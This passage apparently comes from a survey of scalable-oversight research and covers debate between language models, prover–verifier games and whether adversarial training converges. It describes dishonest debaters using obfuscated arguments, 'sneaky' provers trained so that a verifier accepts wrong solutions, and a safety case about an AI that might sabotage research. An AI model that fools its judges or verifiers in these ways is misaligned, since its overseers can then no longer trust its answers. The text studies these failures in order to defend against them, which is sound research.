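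Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without debate, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. The debaters became more persuasive by choosing among several candidate arguments, again without adversarial training.

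*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters on their own debates, using a variant of DPO. Model judges then answered reading questions more accurately. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy in this way, which suggests that the opponent helped. However, the questions had known answers, and the judge was not learning at the same time.

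A dishonest debater may also exploit its opponent's limits. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments with so many steps that an honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the flaw. In the proof example, neither side would know which half to examine, so the search would fail in its first round.

### Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to GAN training by updating the judge. They trained a small language model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers were correct. Larger models, the provers, wrote the solutions. Helpful provers earned high rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while sneaky provers earned them for incorrect solutions that it accepted.

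In the useful equilibrium, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects the sneaky prover's incorrect ones, however well written they are. Both conditions are needed, because a verifier that rejects everything is useless even though it can't be fooled, and the helpful prover has no incentive to write clearly if the verifier accepts everything.

In each round of training, Kirchner and colleagues fitted a verifier to labelled solutions, froze it, and trained the provers against it with reinforcement learning. They then used the new solutions to help train the next verifier. This resembles RLHF with a periodically retrained reward model more than a GAN, in which both networks change almost continuously.

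Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the verifier's greater robustness did not extend to them. The method also gave lower accuracy than training on correct answers alone.

Every verifier learned from the known answers to the problems. The experiment is good evidence that alternating updates can work when the labels are correct, but it didn't test problems that nobody can check. A verifier trained on people's mistaken labels would reward the sneaky prover's most convincing wrong solutions.

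### Whether the opposing models converge

Debate and prover–verifier games depend on reaching a good equilibrium, but two learners can circle an equilibrium forever, as in the xy game. The same can happen in rock–paper–scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. If each player keeps shifting towards the move that beats the opponent's recent play, both may cycle through the three moves, and under some learning rules only their average play over time approaches the equilibrium. Developers normally deploy the latest version of a model, not an average over its training history, so convergence of the average may not help them.

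Recent theory has done more to improve the equilibrium of debate than to show that training will reach it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate to address obfuscated arguments. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other assigns each a probability instead of having to find the flaw. Under these rules, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that the arguments are stable, roughly meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. It shows what good strategies can achieve but does not guarantee that gradient training on neural networks will find them.

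*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what training would have to achieve. It considers an AI that does research inside a company and might sabotage it. The argument for safety requires that the model has become good at the debate game and that good play implies the model is mostly honest. The model must also explore enough strategies during training, since it cannot learn from a winning honest argument it never tries. Finally, it must stay honest after deployment, which the sketch proposes to ensure through continued training.

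Experiments on language models give mixed evidence about how steadily adversarial training proceeds. RARO trained more steadily on mathematics than on poetry, and the discriminator that Ma and colleagues trained lapsed briefly despite its pool of past comparisons. Neither study trained two debaters before a judge, and both had reference answers that let the training program label every comparison. Debate on questions that people cannot check would lack those labels, so developers would have trouble telling whether the debaters had converged on honest arguments or on persuasive ones.
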